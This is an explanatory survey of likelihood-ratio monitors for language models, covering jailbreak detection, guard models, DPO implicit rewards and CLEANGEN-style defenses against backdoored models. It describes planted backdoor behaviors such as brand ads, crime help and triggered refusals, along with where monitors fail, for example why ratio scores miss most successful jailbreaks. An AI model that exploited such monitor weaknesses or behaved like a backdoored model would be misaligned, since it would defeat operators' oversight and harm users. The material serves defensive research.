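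But every example of bad behavior also has a topic and a style. A model trained on bad medical advice also learns to expect medical text. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the log-ratio for four replies.

| Reply | From topic and style | From behavior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Sound medical advice | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Dangerous financial advice | −3 | 3 | 0 |
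| Sound financial advice | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Within each subject, the dangerous reply scores higher than the sound one, but any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous financial advice also flags the sound medical advice.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training can leave strong marks on a model. They ran 33 model organisms and the models they were fine-tuned from on ordinary web text, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the differences translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference in this model and asked it for a joke about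 a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

An AI agent that had these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, after sending at most five prompts to each pair of models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These traces are differences in activations, while a monitor compares likelihoods, but one of the experiments connects the two. Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along the direction of the trace in models they had trained to believe false facts, using the original model's activations. This made the fine-tuning text less probable in all three models they tested, and unrelated web text more probable in two of them. So the trace had been shifting probabilities, including those of text on other subjects. The researchers didn't compute likelihood ratios, but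 a ratio between the fine-tuned and original models would include this shift.

More varied training data leaves weaker traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed web text into a set of 40,000 documents containing false facts, even one web text for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. The mixing could also make the models learn the false facts less well, with the largest drop in the smallest Llama model. The broad training that produces a chat model left few traces or none. These results suggest that a skewed reference should learn its bad behavior from examples on many subjects, mixed with ordinary text.

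Another remedy is to fine-tune the ordinary model too, on good answers to the same questions. In the example, a second copy trained on sound medical advice would also assign higher probability to medical text, so the effects of topic and style would mostly cancel. The dangerous replies would then score about 4 and 3, and the sound ones about −2 and −1.

The two models may also differ in ability. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows two organisms that display the intended behavior at similar rates but have vastly different chat abilities. A reference model that lost ability in training gives well-written replies too little probability, so a harmful reply could score lower just because it is competent.

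A bad copy might also partly revert to an earlier version of the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of a Qwen model assigned to the same harmful reply. The pretrained version and a version that had developed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code assigned it about the same high probability, while the chat version assigned it a lower one. This was only one reply, but if the pattern is general, a ratio between the misaligned and chat versions would partly measure what chat training had changed. Chat training changes tone and format as well as safety, so blunt or badly formatted text might get a high score.

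### Spam filtering

Spam is a favorable case because its subject and style largely make it spam. Zhang and colleagues tested their spam score, which compares a copy of Llama 2 trained on spam with one trained on legitimate messages. They also tested a version that replaces the spam-trained copy with the pretrained model, for operators who have no spam to train on. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model on SMS messages, SpamAssassin emails and Enron emails.

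| Score | SMS | SpamAssassin | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, no spam data | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.721 |
| Ratio with pretrained reference, no spam data | 0.866 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Ratio with spam-trained reference | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Best trained classifier | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On text messages, training the reference on spam raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000, matching the best classifiers. At the threshold that caught 95% of spam, the share of legitimate messages flagged fell from 48.7% to zero. When the reference wasn't trained on spam, the ratio did worse than plain likelihood on text messages and slightly worse on SpamAssassin, the two collections that depart from fluent language. Model size mattered much less than the choice of reference, and a larger model didn't help. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio's AUROC on text messages fell to 0.810.

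Naive Bayes filters have long compared a model of spam with a model of legitimate mail, using word counts. For each word in a message, the filter divides the word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail, then multiplies the results. On text messages it reached an AUROC of 0.988, so word frequencies alone are enough to separate most spam from legitimate messages. At 95% recall, however, it flagged 11.3% of legitimate messages, while the ratio using a spam-trained language model flagged none.

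These tests give little evidence of how the ratio would handle new kinds of spam, because the reference model was trained on the same collections that supplied the test messages. Message length could also have affected the scores, as it did for a spam detector that Saghir tested.

### A test on jailbreaks

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, tested whether a skewed reference could detect jailbreaks. Their paper is mainly a theory of why a model's behavior can change within a few tokens. It treats the model as a mixture of several parts, which in this case are a safe part and an unsafe one:

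p(x) = w × p_unsafe(x) + (1 − w) × p_safe(x)

The weight w is the unsafe part's share of the model's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unsafe part produced a text x is w × p_unsafe(x) / p(x). A text that is much more probable under the unsafe part than under the whole model is therefore likely to have come from a jailbreak.

Because nobody can extract the unsafe part and run it alone, Li, Karan and Chen replaced it with a LoRA fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained not to refuse harmful prompts, and compared this with the original model. The harmless examples included ordinary conversations and requests that sound dangerous but aren't, all of which the original model was willing to answer. The harmful examples covered seven types of attack. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded, meaning that an automated judge had found the model's reply both harmful and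 helpful to the attacker.

They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless examples. The table shows the range and unweighted average of recall across the seven types of attack.

| Score | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | 0% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of the reply | 0% | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Original model's probability of the prompt | 0% | 57.6% | 11.2% |
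| Original model's probability of the reply | 0.6% | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 66.3% | 100% | 90.4% |

A detector that flagged examples at random would have a recall of 1%, so the ratio did only slightly better than chance. The original model's probability of the reply, used alone, did better than the reply's ratio on six of the seven types of attack. In these cases, dividing by that probability seems to have removed useful information. The activation classifier did far better than either. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the classifier was trained to detect jailbreaks and the ratio used no labeled attacks, but an operator choosing a monitor would still pick the classifier.

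### Why the ratio missed most jailbreaks

Li, Karan and Chen suggest that the ratio did poorly because the copy was only a stand-in for the model's unsafe part. This is plausible, because training a model not to refuse may change much else about it, and may not reproduce how the original model behaves after a successful attack. They didn't test other stand-ins, so we can't tell from their results how much a better one would help.

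Two other explanations are inferences from results elsewhere. The first is the limit on one-reference scores, under which a model writes text with a ratio of k or more at most 1/k of the time. The limit applies here because the original model wrote the harmful replies and its probability is in the denominator. The second uses the mixture formula to reach a similar conclusion. Since p(x) is at least w × p_unsafe(x), the ratio of the unsafe part to the whole model can't exceed 1/w. If an attack produces harmful replies 80% of the time, w is 0.8 for that prompt and the ratio is at most 1.25. On a harmless prompt, a copy that never refuses should behave much like the original, so the ratio will also be close to 1. The more reliable the attack, the less the ratio for harmful replies can exceed the ratio for harmless ones.

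How much this mattered depends on the threshold and on how often the attacks worked. If a threshold of 20 flagged 1% of harmless replies, the monitor could catch at most 5% of the replies to an attack that always works. The limit is looser for attacks that usually fail, because the researchers kept only successful ones. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the monitor could catch up to half of the successful replies at the same threshold. The limit can't explain why the ratio did even worse on prompts, since the original model didn't write them.

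The other inference is that the copy was skewed in the wrong way. It learned not to refuse, and a model usually refuses in its first few words. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) measured how probable harmful replies were under Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its pretrained base model. The first token was the least probable. From the second token to the eighth, the harmful reply was about as probable under the chat model as under the pretrained model, or more so. Safety training had made the model less likely to start a harmful reply but had done little to make the rest of the reply less likely.

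If removing refusals mostly reverses this training, the copy and the original will differ at the start of a reply and agree on most of what follows. In a 300-token reply, only the first few tokens would provide signal, and the rest would add noise. A successful jailbreak may remove even that signal, because it gets the original model to start answering too. Such a narrow difference between the models would also explain the poor results on prompts, since learning to answer harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach a model to predict which requests it will receive.

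The spam experiment had neither problem. The limit didn't apply because neither reference had generated the messages, and there was no mismatch because the skewed reference was trained on the kind of text it had to detect. In the jailbreak test, replacing the original Llama with an unrelated good model would also avoid the limit, but it wouldn't fix the mismatch. Training the bad reference on successful jailbreaks would reduce the mismatch, but this would require a collection of attacks and might not help detect new ones.

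### One model in both roles

Using a single model for both references removes differences in ability between them. Wang and Chang (2022) did this with GPT-2 in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*. They used one prompt to request a text containing insults, slurs or other toxic content, and another to request a text without them. Their detector labeled a social media post toxic if it was more probable after the first prompt.

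The performance measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over the toxic and harmless classes, F1 was between 0.48 and 0.54 on three collections of posts, where random guessing would give about 0.50. Adding a few unlabeled posts to the prompts raised it to between 0.57 and 0.60. F1 also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On one collection of hate speech, it fell from 0.54 to 0.39 when the prompt asked for "offensive or toxic content" instead of mentioning ethnic slurs and the group they targeted.

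Larger versions of GPT-2 did better, and current models follow instructions far more reliably, so these scores are a poor guide to what prompting can do now. The sensitivity to wording will probably remain a problem, because the prompt has to define the behavior precisely. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction in Language Models* (2022) used the same kind of prompted pair to steer a model's writing rather than to monitor it.

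*Prefix Probing* (2025) compares different texts under one model, rather than one text under two models or two prompts. Given a user's request, it compares how likely the model is to begin its reply with the opening words of typical refusals and with those of typical agreements. If refusals are relatively probable, the request is likely to be harmful. This method uses the tokens where safety training has the most effect, but it relies on the model's inclination to refuse, which a successful jailbreak removes.

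The strongest results for a safe-versus-unsafe ratio come from a model that learned both roles from labeled data. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model called LLaDA-Guard. An ordinary guard model reads a conversation and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard is given each label in turn and measures how well it explains the text:

score = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

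The text is either the user's prompt or the assistant's reply, and it counts as unsafe if its score is above zero. When the text is a reply, the prompt is part of the context under both labels.

LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It estimates each likelihood by hiding a random 15% of the tokens and measuring how much probability it gives to the correct ones, averaged over three random choices of tokens to hide. Scoring a text under both labels therefore takes six passes through the model. Averaging over more random choices makes the estimate more reliable.

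Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. One part of the training loss rewards the model for making the text more probable under the correct label than under the wrong one. With only that part, the model could give the text a very low probability under both labels, as long as the correct label's was higher. A second part therefore rewards high probability under the correct label.

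The table compares LLaDA-Guard with three other guard models. F1 and AUPRC are averages over six test sets that weren't used in training. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, and higher is better. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, such as a question about killing a mosquito, that each model correctly accepted.

| Guard model | F1 | AUPRC | Harmless prompts accepted |
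|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 92.7 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 92.7 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 of the 13 models tested, though its lead over WildGuard was tiny and Qwen3Guard was better at ranking. It had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, accepting more of them than the other two top performers. Its probabilities were also the most accurate, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard.

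Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge only the reply. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of replies judged unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The prompt appears in both the numerator and denominator of LLaDA-Guard's ratio, so much of its influence cancels out. Two guard models with separate instructions for judging prompts and replies had increases of less than half a point, so a ratio isn't the only way to solve this problem.

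To find out whether the ratio helped, the researchers also had LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly, using the same weights. The ratio gave a higher F1 on every test set in this comparison, by about 4 points on average. But the researchers had trained those weights for computing the ratio. A fairer test would compare the ratio with a second copy of the model trained to predict labels.

Unlike the copy of Llama in the jailbreak test, LLaDA-Guard was trained on safe and unsafe examples together. Its training directly rewarded a ratio that told them apart, which favored ignoring any topic or style that the two groups shared. The copy of Llama was trained only to stop refusing, and nothing in its training rewarded a useful ratio. An operator with thousands of labeled examples can train a ratio like LLaDA-Guard's, but could instead use them to train an ordinary guard model, which needs only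 one pass to judge a text.

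## Reading the ratio as a learned reward

Developers who train a model on people's preferences already have both the model from before this training and the model from after it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the log-ratio of the two models' likelihoods for a reply can be read as a reward, a score for how good the reply is according to those preferences. A monitor could use this score without anyone training a separate classifier.

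### From preferences to a log-ratio

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. The model writes two replies to each prompt, and people choose the better one. In the standard method, developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two rewards into the chance that people prefer the first reply:

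P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

A difference of 2, for example, means that people prefer the first reply 88% of the time.

Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model's replies earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the trained model, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the goal is to maximize the average over π's replies of

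r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. To find the best π, define a new distribution that multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

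r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the goal gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible trained model, and β times its log-ratio to the starting model equals the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

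Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this result to avoid training a separate reward model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for two replies to one prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers can train the language model directly on people's choices. Researchers call β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] the implicit reward and call the output of a separate reward model an explicit reward.

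The result doesn't guarantee that the implicit reward is what people wanted. Any trained model is the best possible model for some reward, since we can define the reward as its log-ratio. If the people who compared replies tended to choose flattering ones, those replies will have high implicit rewards.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit every prompt

Suppose β is 1 and each of two prompts has only two possible replies. The rewards and starting probabilities are invented, and the formula for π* gives the rest.

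| Prompt | Reply | Reward | Starting model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | Clear instructions | 3 | 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.09 |
| How do I boil an egg? | Rambling instructions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0148 | −1.91 |
| Write a joke about my coworker | A feeble joke | 0 | 0.1 | 0.691 | 1.93 |
| Write a joke about my coworker | A cruel insult | −3 | 0.9 | 0.309 | −1.07 |

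For each prompt, the log-ratio ranks the replies correctly, and the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference in reward. But across prompts, the feeble joke has a higher log-ratio than the clear instructions, and a monitor that flagged everything below −1.5 would catch the rambling instructions and miss the insult. The log-ratio leaves out log Z(x), which is 2.91 for the egg prompt and −1.93 for the joke prompt. This term is high when the starting model already gave good replies, so training had little to improve.

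More computation won't recover the missing term, which depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the best trained model unchanged, so that amount can't be calculated from the trained model and the reference model. An operator could instead sample other replies to the same prompt and compare their scores. This would reveal a reply that is unusually bad for its prompt, but it wouldn't show whether all the replies are bad.

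Nor is zero a neutral score. On text that the starting model writes, the average log-ratio is negative whenever training has changed anything.

The limit on one-reference scores also applies when the monitored model is the trained one. In the example, that model still writes the insult 31% of the time, so the insult can't be more than about 3.2 times as probable under the starting model. A bad reply that is still common after training therefore can't have a very low implicit reward.

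### Scoring a reply token by token

The log-ratio of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so each token has an implicit reward of its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive what it means for a fully trained model:

β log [π(token) / π₀(token)] = reward for the token + value after it − value before it

The value is the reward the model can expect from that point on, minus the penalty. A token that commits a reply to a bad course should get a low score immediately, even if the harmful part comes later. A monitor could then stop the reply partway through, or show a reviewer where it went wrong.

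The paper illustrates this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The researchers changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores from a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO-trained model clearly marked both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a chosen example doesn't measure accuracy.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the running total also has an exact meaning: the likelihood ratio of an unfinished reply is the average ratio of the finished replies that the starting model would produce from it. They trained log-ratios on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled only as correct or incorrect. The resulting step scores were better at choosing among 64 solutions than the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each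 step by sampling many continuations, and they needed less than 1/38 of the training data.

Choosing among finished solutions is easier than finding the mistake in one. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on whole solutions constrains only the total reward, so many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit the same labels. Yuan and colleagues' formula still holds, but the continuations it averages over may include many unlike anything in the training data. Gao and colleagues instead trained the average log-ratio at every point in a solution to predict whether the solution would turn out correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the F1 for locating errors rose to 39.1, from 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for the earlier method. Accuracy at choosing the best solution rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. A monitor meant to interrupt replies would probably need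 this kind of training, because a ratio from ordinary DPO may rank finished replies reasonably well but locate the error at the wrong token.

Another problem is that log-ratios don't reflect how rare a token is. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has the same log-ratio as one that rises from 0.0009 to 0.9. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reduces the influence of very rare tokens by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In a monitor, this would suppress false alarms from rare tokens, but it could also hide a harmful token that has low probability under both models.

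### Comparisons with separately trained reward models

Researchers usually test a reward by how often it ranks the better of two replies higher, where guessing gives 50%. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the missing prompt term doesn't affect the result. The term can matter when a monitor uses one threshold for all prompts, so such a monitor could do worse than these accuracies suggest.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit and an implicit reward on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments on new examples from the training collection, and in more than 90% on other collections. Across five kinds of unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

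*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences, and not always in the same direction. The table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, with replies reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
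| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New examples from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's failures to its dependence on particular words. An explicit reward model scores a reply from the network's internal representation of it. Replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to others. An implicit reward rises only when the reply's own tokens become more probable, and raising the probability of "agree" can lower the probability of "concur".

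The researchers demonstrated the effect with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Training favored four replies that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement, and both kinds of reward learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit reward still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, which means that training had led the implicit reward to rank reworded disagreement above reworded agreement. Eight replies is a very narrow training set, and the accuracies in the table show that the effect is usually weaker with realistic data.

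Razin and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, slightly better than the explicit one, even though its model couldn't produce any correct routes.

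Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in a monitor, because an attacker can ask for a harmful reply in unusual language or in translation. The weakness also appears in a newer test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which checks whether reward models pick the reply that fits when a prompt calls for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family was right in 62.7% of comparisons, while the implicit reward from its DPO counterpart was right in 55.4%.

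Some of the evidence favors the ratio over explicit rewards. The ratio's 72.0% accuracy on math and code after training on chat is almost ten points higher than the explicit reward's. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether rewards respond to subtle errors rather than style, reports that DPO models beat classifiers trained on the same preference data. The DPO models' accuracy fell considerably without the starting model's likelihood, which suggests that the ratio itself was useful. *RewardBench* (2024) found a similar loss, and notes that some developers don't clearly document which starting model they used. But Yuan and colleagues could drop the starting model with little or no loss in performance when they built their reward from a strong model that had already been through preference training.

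### Recognizing machine-written text

In *Alignment Imprint*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a chat model and the pretrained base model behind it. Two stages of training separate these models. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and format its answers, and preference training then raises the reward. If each stage multiplies a text's probability by a factor that depends on its quality, the log-ratio is a sum of two parts:

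log p_chat(x) − log p_base(x) = V(x) + R(x)/β − C

V(x) is the instruction-tuning part, R(x) is the reward, and C is a constant. The formula treats x as a complete text with no prompt, so C doesn't vary with the prompt and a single threshold is reasonable. This is a simplification, because the real training uses prompts.

Wu and colleagues used the ratio to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They scored text from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two other models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. Their adjusted score, LAPD, multiplies each token's log-ratio by how unlikely the token is under the chat model, then measures how far the total is from the value expected under the base model's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC on three kinds of writing.

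| Score | News | Stories | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's likelihood | 0.696 | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| Chat model's likelihood | 0.700 | 0.873 | 0.792 |
| Log-ratio | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.977 |
| LAPD | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

On news, neither likelihood works well alone, but their difference separates human from machine-written text almost completely. At a threshold that flagged 0.5% of human writing, the plain log-ratio detected between 64% and 78% of the machine-written text, and LAPD detected between 89% and 94%. The plain ratio is less dependable on more varied material. On M4, a benchmark covering many sources, its AUROC was 0.705, lower than the 0.776 for likelihood alone, while LAPD reached 0.880.

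These results show that the ratio responds strongly to a writing style that chat models from different companies share. A model fine-tuned only to stop refusing may differ too narrowly from the original, while a chat model differs very broadly from its base model. A fluent, well-organized reply with dangerous instructions could therefore get a higher implicit reward than a blunt but harmless message from a person. Wu and colleagues did not test harmful text, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

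An operator who has the instruction-tuned model from before preference training can use it in the denominator instead of the base model, which removes the instruction-tuning part of the ratio. In theory, this leaves only the reward and a constant. But *PoEM* (2026) suggests that preference training also changes models in ways that aren't specific to the reward. It compares ten models trained on different rewards. For the typical model, the other nine models' log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in its log-ratio, while their rewards explained only 50% of the variation in its reward.

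## Detecting hidden backdoors with a clean reference model

A likelihood ratio between two versions of a model reflects whatever the training between them changed, including hidden changes such as backdoors. A backdoored model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, so testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to see the bad behavior. A clean reference model never learned that behavior, so it assigns low probability to the backdoor's output even when the trigger is present.

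### Replacing suspicious tokens

CLEANGEN, the defense by Li and colleagues, uses this difference while the monitored model is writing. The monitored model drafts four tokens, and the reference model checks them in one pass. If a token's ratio reaches 20, CLEANGEN deletes that token and any drafted after it. The reference model then writes one replacement token, and the monitored model continues from there.

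In one example, when asked what a polygon is, a model with a backdoor that advertises a brand ended its definition with the McDonald's logo. With CLEANGEN running, the definition mentioned no brand.

The best number of tokens to draft depends on how often the program deletes one. If the program flags a share q of tokens and checks them in groups of h, writing takes about

(h + 1) × q / (1 − (1 − q)^h)

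times as long as it would without the defense, assuming that both models take equally long per pass. Li and colleagues measured q at 0.089, which makes four the best group size and predicts a factor of 1.43. The measured average of 1.30 was lower, with a range from 1.19 to 1.50 across the five attacks.

The table shows attack success, the share of test prompts that produced the planted behavior. All the backdoored models had 7 billion parameters. Pruning means deleting some of a model's weights to try to remove the backdoor.

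| Planted behavior | No defense | Fine-tuning on clean data | Pruning and fine-tuning | CLEANGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative statements about a politician | 35% | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| An unwanted line of code | 45% | 38% | 9% | 0% |
| Mentions of a brand | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Help with a crime, after an innocent first question | 65% | 76% | 2% | 2% |
| Help with a crime, in a single request | 77% | 12% | 11% | 3% |

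Pruning and fine-tuning came closest to CLEANGEN but lowered the models' scores on MT-bench, which rates answers out of ten, by between 0.9 and 2.3 points. CLEANGEN lowered scores by at most 0.04 points, and two models scored slightly higher with it.

The reference didn't have to be perfectly clean. When Li and colleagues used references with a different backdoor from the monitored model's, attack success stayed at or below 5% in all six combinations. References built from four different Llama models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, gave similar results.

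CLEANGEN corrects text without reporting anything, and it would be hard to turn into an alarm. On ordinary prompts it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. Those replacements are harmless when the new token is as good as the original, but an alarm that flagged even 3% of tokens would go off about six times in a normal 200-token reply. Counting the flagged tokens wouldn't reliably separate triggered replies from normal ones. With the code attack, CLEANGEN replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, because the planted line was a small part of the program.

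### Later tests by other groups

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested CLEANGEN on three backdoors that made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer with a fixed, irrelevant sentence. CLEANGEN cut attack success from 90–99.6% to zero and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. One backdoor responded to the emotional tone of a prompt rather than a fixed phrase. It still succeeded 99% of the time against a filter that removes odd words, and 94% of the time after further training on clean data. CLEANGEN examines only the output, so the form of the trigger made no difference. Liu and colleagues caution that they had a trusted reference model suited to the same task, and that the result may not hold without one.

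*CROW* (Min, Pham et al., 2025) tested two planted behaviors, each with five kinds of trigger. CLEANGEN completely stopped a model from insulting users but did much less to stop it from refusing harmless requests. The paper's own defense, also called CROW, briefly retrains the model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. It cut triggered refusals to below 3% for four of the triggers and to 20% for the fifth. CLEANGEN preserved answer quality better, but it leaves the backdoor in place, so the bad behavior returns if the defense is turned off.

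*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favorable results, using a backdoored model that sorts short texts into categories. CLEANGEN eliminated a planted word unrelated to the task, but when the planted output was the wrong label, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

| Planted output | Success without CLEANGEN | Success with CLEANGEN | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
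| Irrelevant sentence | 90–99.6% | 0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Irrelevant word | 100% | 0% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Insult | 5–65% | 0% | Min and colleagues |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 55–99% | 11–67% | Min and colleagues |
| Wrong label | 96% | 70–72% | Yuan and colleagues |

The threshold can explain most of this pattern. No token has a probability above 1 under the monitored model, so a ratio of 20 is possible only if the token's probability under the reference is 5% or less. Any token with a higher reference probability goes undetected, however strongly the backdoor favors it. An insult in the middle of a recipe has a reference probability far below 5%, but a wrong label may not. If the label's reference probability is 15%, the ratio can't exceed 6.7. A threshold of 5 would catch that label, but it would also flag correct labels whenever the reference's prediction was uncertain.

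Refusals are an intermediate case. Many ordinary answers begin with "I", and a refusal follows naturally from an opening apology, so only a token or two near the start may be improbable enough to flag. This explanation fits the numbers, but none of these papers tested it.

CLEANGEN also made Yuan and colleagues' model much worse at its normal task of recognizing hate speech. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The likely cause is the reference model, which they had fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. Such a model may give low probability to the correct labels for other tasks, and CLEANGEN then replaces those labels with the reference's own predictions. This mismatch between tasks may also have inflated the 70% figure. If the reference gave the wrong label 40% of the time, replacing every label would still leave attack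 success at 40%.

The method works only if the reference model does the same task well, assigns the planted output a low probability, and does not have the same backdoor, since a fault shared by both models cancels out of the ratio.

### What a cap on the ratio guarantees

The evidence for CLEANGEN is experimental, but a cap on the likelihood ratio can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a system writes each text x with probability p(x), a trusted model would write it with probability r(x), and p(x) is never more than k times r(x). Adding up over all harmful texts gives

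p(harmful) = Σ p(x) ≤ k × Σ r(x) = k × r(harmful)

If the trusted model writes something harmful once in a million replies and k is 20, the system does so at most once in 50,000. The same inequality holds for every possible set of texts, so nobody has to recognize or even define harmful text.

The cap has to apply to whole texts, but CLEANGEN's threshold applies to single tokens. If each of ten tokens has a ratio just under 20, the ratio for all ten is almost 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. Even if the trusted model did harm only once in a trillion replies, a ratio that high would allow the other model to do harm in every reply. To keep the ratio of a 100-token reply below 20, the token ratios could average only about 1.03. CLEANGEN worked in these tests because most of the planted outputs contained at least one very improbable token, but a backdoor that made many tokens somewhat more likely could pass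 every check.

A system can enforce a cap on whole texts by letting the monitored model finish its reply x, then accepting the reply with probability k × r(x) / p(x), or always if that number is above 1. Here p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities that the monitored model and the trusted model assign to x. If the system rejects the reply, the trusted model writes a new one. A given text x can come from the monitored model with probability at most k × r(x), or from the trusted model with probability at most r(x), so the system as a whole has a cap of k + 1.

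The inequality also holds for good replies, which limits how useful the monitored model can be. If the trusted model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a cap of 20 keeps the system's success rate to at most 2%, even if the monitored model could solve the problem every time.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a 2016 design for AI agents on this kind of cap. The design addresses the risk that an agent will pursue its stated goal in ways its operators never intended. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

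Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and picks an action from that share at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities. Each action in the top share becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and the agent never takes the others. With q at 1%, the agent therefore does harm at most 100 times as often as it would if it sampled from the whole trusted distribution.

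Among all agents with a cap of 1/q, a quantilizer scores highest on its goal because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows before moving on to the next best. Choosing the best of several replies has a similar guarantee. If a program draws 100 replies from a trusted model and keeps the best, it can keep a particular reply x only if x is among the 100, which happens with probability at most 100 × r(x).

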